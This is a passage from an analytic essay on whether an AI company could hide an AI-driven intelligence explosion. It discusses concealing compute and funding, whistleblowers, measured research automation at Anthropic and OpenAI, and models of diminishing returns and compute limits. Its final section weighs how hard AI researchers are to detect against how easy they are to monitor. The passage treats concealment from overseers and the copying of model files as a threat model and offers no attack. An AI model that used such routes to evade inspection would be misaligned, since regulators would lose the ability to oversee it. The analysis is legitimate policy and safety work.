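A company might need customers to train its best system, the exception Kokotajlo allows. But it needs them least when training a system to do AI research, because its own researchers can use the system every day and report what went wrong.

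Foreign intelligence services would probably find out. The author treats this mainly as a reason a government might not insist on secrecy. A company that wants to avoid protests or a takeover by its own government still has a reason to keep quiet, even if a foreign government knows.

Data centres are visible, but the company would have built most of them before the explosion began. An analyst could in principle add up a company's chips and subtract an estimate of how many serve its customers, but would need to know how much computing each product uses. The company could also move its customers to a small, cheap model that is still competitive, and use most of its chips for research.

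Raising capital is a harder problem, because investors like to see growing sales. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost somewhere between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10–100 billion as the main case. The full range is too wide to be very informative, but private companies have paid for projects in the main-case range before, including the $54 billion Gorgon gas project. Even $100 billion is about a seventh of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Besides selling weaker models, an AI company could use its best one in a business such as quantitative trading, where it would need hardly any customers.

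Hiding an AGI is riskier for a publicly listed company, because its shareholders could accuse it of misleading them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest share offering ever.

One reader of the post objected that progress would probably be gradual, that competitors would keep any one company from getting far ahead, and that companies had mostly been open so far. The author replied that progress can be gradual inside a company and look sudden from outside. If a company waits three months before releasing each model, outsiders are three months behind. If the company then starts working twice as fast but keeps the same delay, outsiders are behind by what used to be six months of progress.

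The author also wrote in 2025 that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. That is out of date: Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 were all better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

An employee who speaks up still has to convince people. The author thinks the public would dismiss a claim like "our AI is massively speeding up research" as hype, because AI companies and their admirers make such claims all the time. People might take more seriously a report that an AI system had caused real harm. A reader suggested that whistleblowers would need proof, such as records of the system doing research on its own or a large number of internal messages. The author agreed and became somewhat more hopeful that employees could convince people.

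Events in November 2026 suggest that the worry is justified. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that AI was speeding up their research, yet many people were surprised when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi found their surprise odd, since people with inside information had been saying much the same thing loudly for some time. Apparently many outsiders gave these statements little weight until an independent group had seen the data. A whistleblower with no such group to turn to would have a harder time being believed.

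### How much research AI systems already do

A company can't replace its researchers with AI systems that only help them, so the argument depends on how much of the research is automated. The most detailed figures come from the companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February.

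Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude did at least large parts under close direction. It did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

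Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-produced work.

The best outside evidence is METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. METR's central estimate was that the pace of work on well-specified tasks had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's analysis was independent, but the test scores and other internal data came from Anthropic.

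METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace doubled, for example, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Readers cannot check the 80% estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work. They thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Such answers are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because the sample was small and partly because it had found in its own research that people are bad at judging this kind of speed-up.

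Even so, the two figures could both be right. Some of the work may be 12 times faster while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as ever. By Amdahl's law, the whole would then go twice as fast if the unchanged part made up 45% of the original time:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This too is the company's own assessment. In October, its agents still couldn't complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so the intern must often need help. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

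An outside test was less encouraging for the companies. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

METR similarly concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to McCandlish's summary in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. At present, a company with thousands of agents has something like a huge engineering department. It still needs experienced people to choose the questions and judge the answers, and nobody knows whether 30 of them would be enough.

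AI agents can already use the code and data behind a published paper to reproduce its results. CORE-Bench tests this ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later. A lab that publishes nothing can therefore have its agents check and adopt other people's ideas much faster than its staff could.

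### Would the research keep getting faster?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, even though discoveries usually get harder to make.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their ability also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes 12 months, and every later one needs *k* times as much research as the one before. The second then takes 12 × *k*/2 months, the third 12 × (*k*/2)², and so on. If *k* is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months, and in theory an unlimited number of them fit into four years. If *k* is 2.5, they take 12, 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows even though people no longer do any of the work.

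Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, and METR's measurement of a single acceleration doesn't show which case we are in. METR looked for obstacles and, according to Zvi, found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The companies' researchers see the newest systems at work, but they also have more incentive to believe that their employer is about to transform the world.

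### Does computing power set the limit?

An AI system can quickly think of many experiments, but running them still requires chips. Scher writes that there is no public answer to how strongly computing power limits frontier research, and that earlier studies disagree. He cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) and Davidson (2025).

Economists often study such questions with a formula like this one, where *Y* is the speed of research, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into it and *K* is the computing power available for experiments:

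*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ determines how easily thinking can replace experiments. If ρ is below zero, extra thinking soon stops helping unless experiments also increase, just as a restaurant with one oven soon stops gaining from extra cooks. If ρ is zero or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, for example by choosing them better. (At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*.) The table shows how many times faster research becomes when thinking increases and the computing power for experiments stays the same.

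| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 270 | none |

The equal weights are only an illustration, but the table shows why the dispute is hard to settle. With ten times as much thinking, all four rows give a speed-up between about 2 and 4, and uncertainty as large as METR's would hide much of the difference between them. With a thousand times as much, research goes either twice as fast or hundreds of times as fast, depending on the row.

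Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of such a model to data from four AI companies. Thinking could replace computing power in one version but not in the other. Davidson accepts that computing power could become a limit, but expects this to happen only after research has sped up a great deal. His view is closest to the row for −0.2, where a thousand times the thinking still brings a tenfold gain.

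The outcome matters less for a hidden lab than one might think, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and a lab would need a great many chips to run thousands of agents at once. Automation reduces the number of people a secret project needs, but not the number of chips. It therefore helps a known company with large data centres far more than a small, unknown lab.

### What AI researchers can't hurry

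Work on causal reasoning and long tasks can happen almost entirely inside a data centre. Agents could try thousands of variations on a small causal simulation in a day, though testing long tasks would take more time.

Speeding up the research wouldn't make the robots move any faster. A five-year robotics programme might spend two years on design and programming, then three years on trials in people's homes. If AI did the design and programming 100 times as fast, that part would take about a week, but the trials would still take three years, and residents would see the robots throughout.

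AI systems that do research could help indirectly by finding methods that need less data. A method that needed a tenth as much would cut 14 years of recording to 1.4 years, which a rich company could manage.

Medicine has the same problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, which takes the possibility of self-improving AI very seriously, accepts that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use until those decades have passed.

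### Harder to find, easier to watch

Scher thinks AI systems that do research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and smaller models run on ordinary home computers. Watching the small number of human experts becomes much less useful once software can do their work.

On the other hand, AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human scientists. Few people would accept inspectors reading every message a human scientist wrote, but Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI system this closely. An inspector could use the same records that help a company catch leaks to trace, step by step, how it had built a secret AGI. The inspector would need a legal right to see the records and would have to obtain them before the company deleted them.
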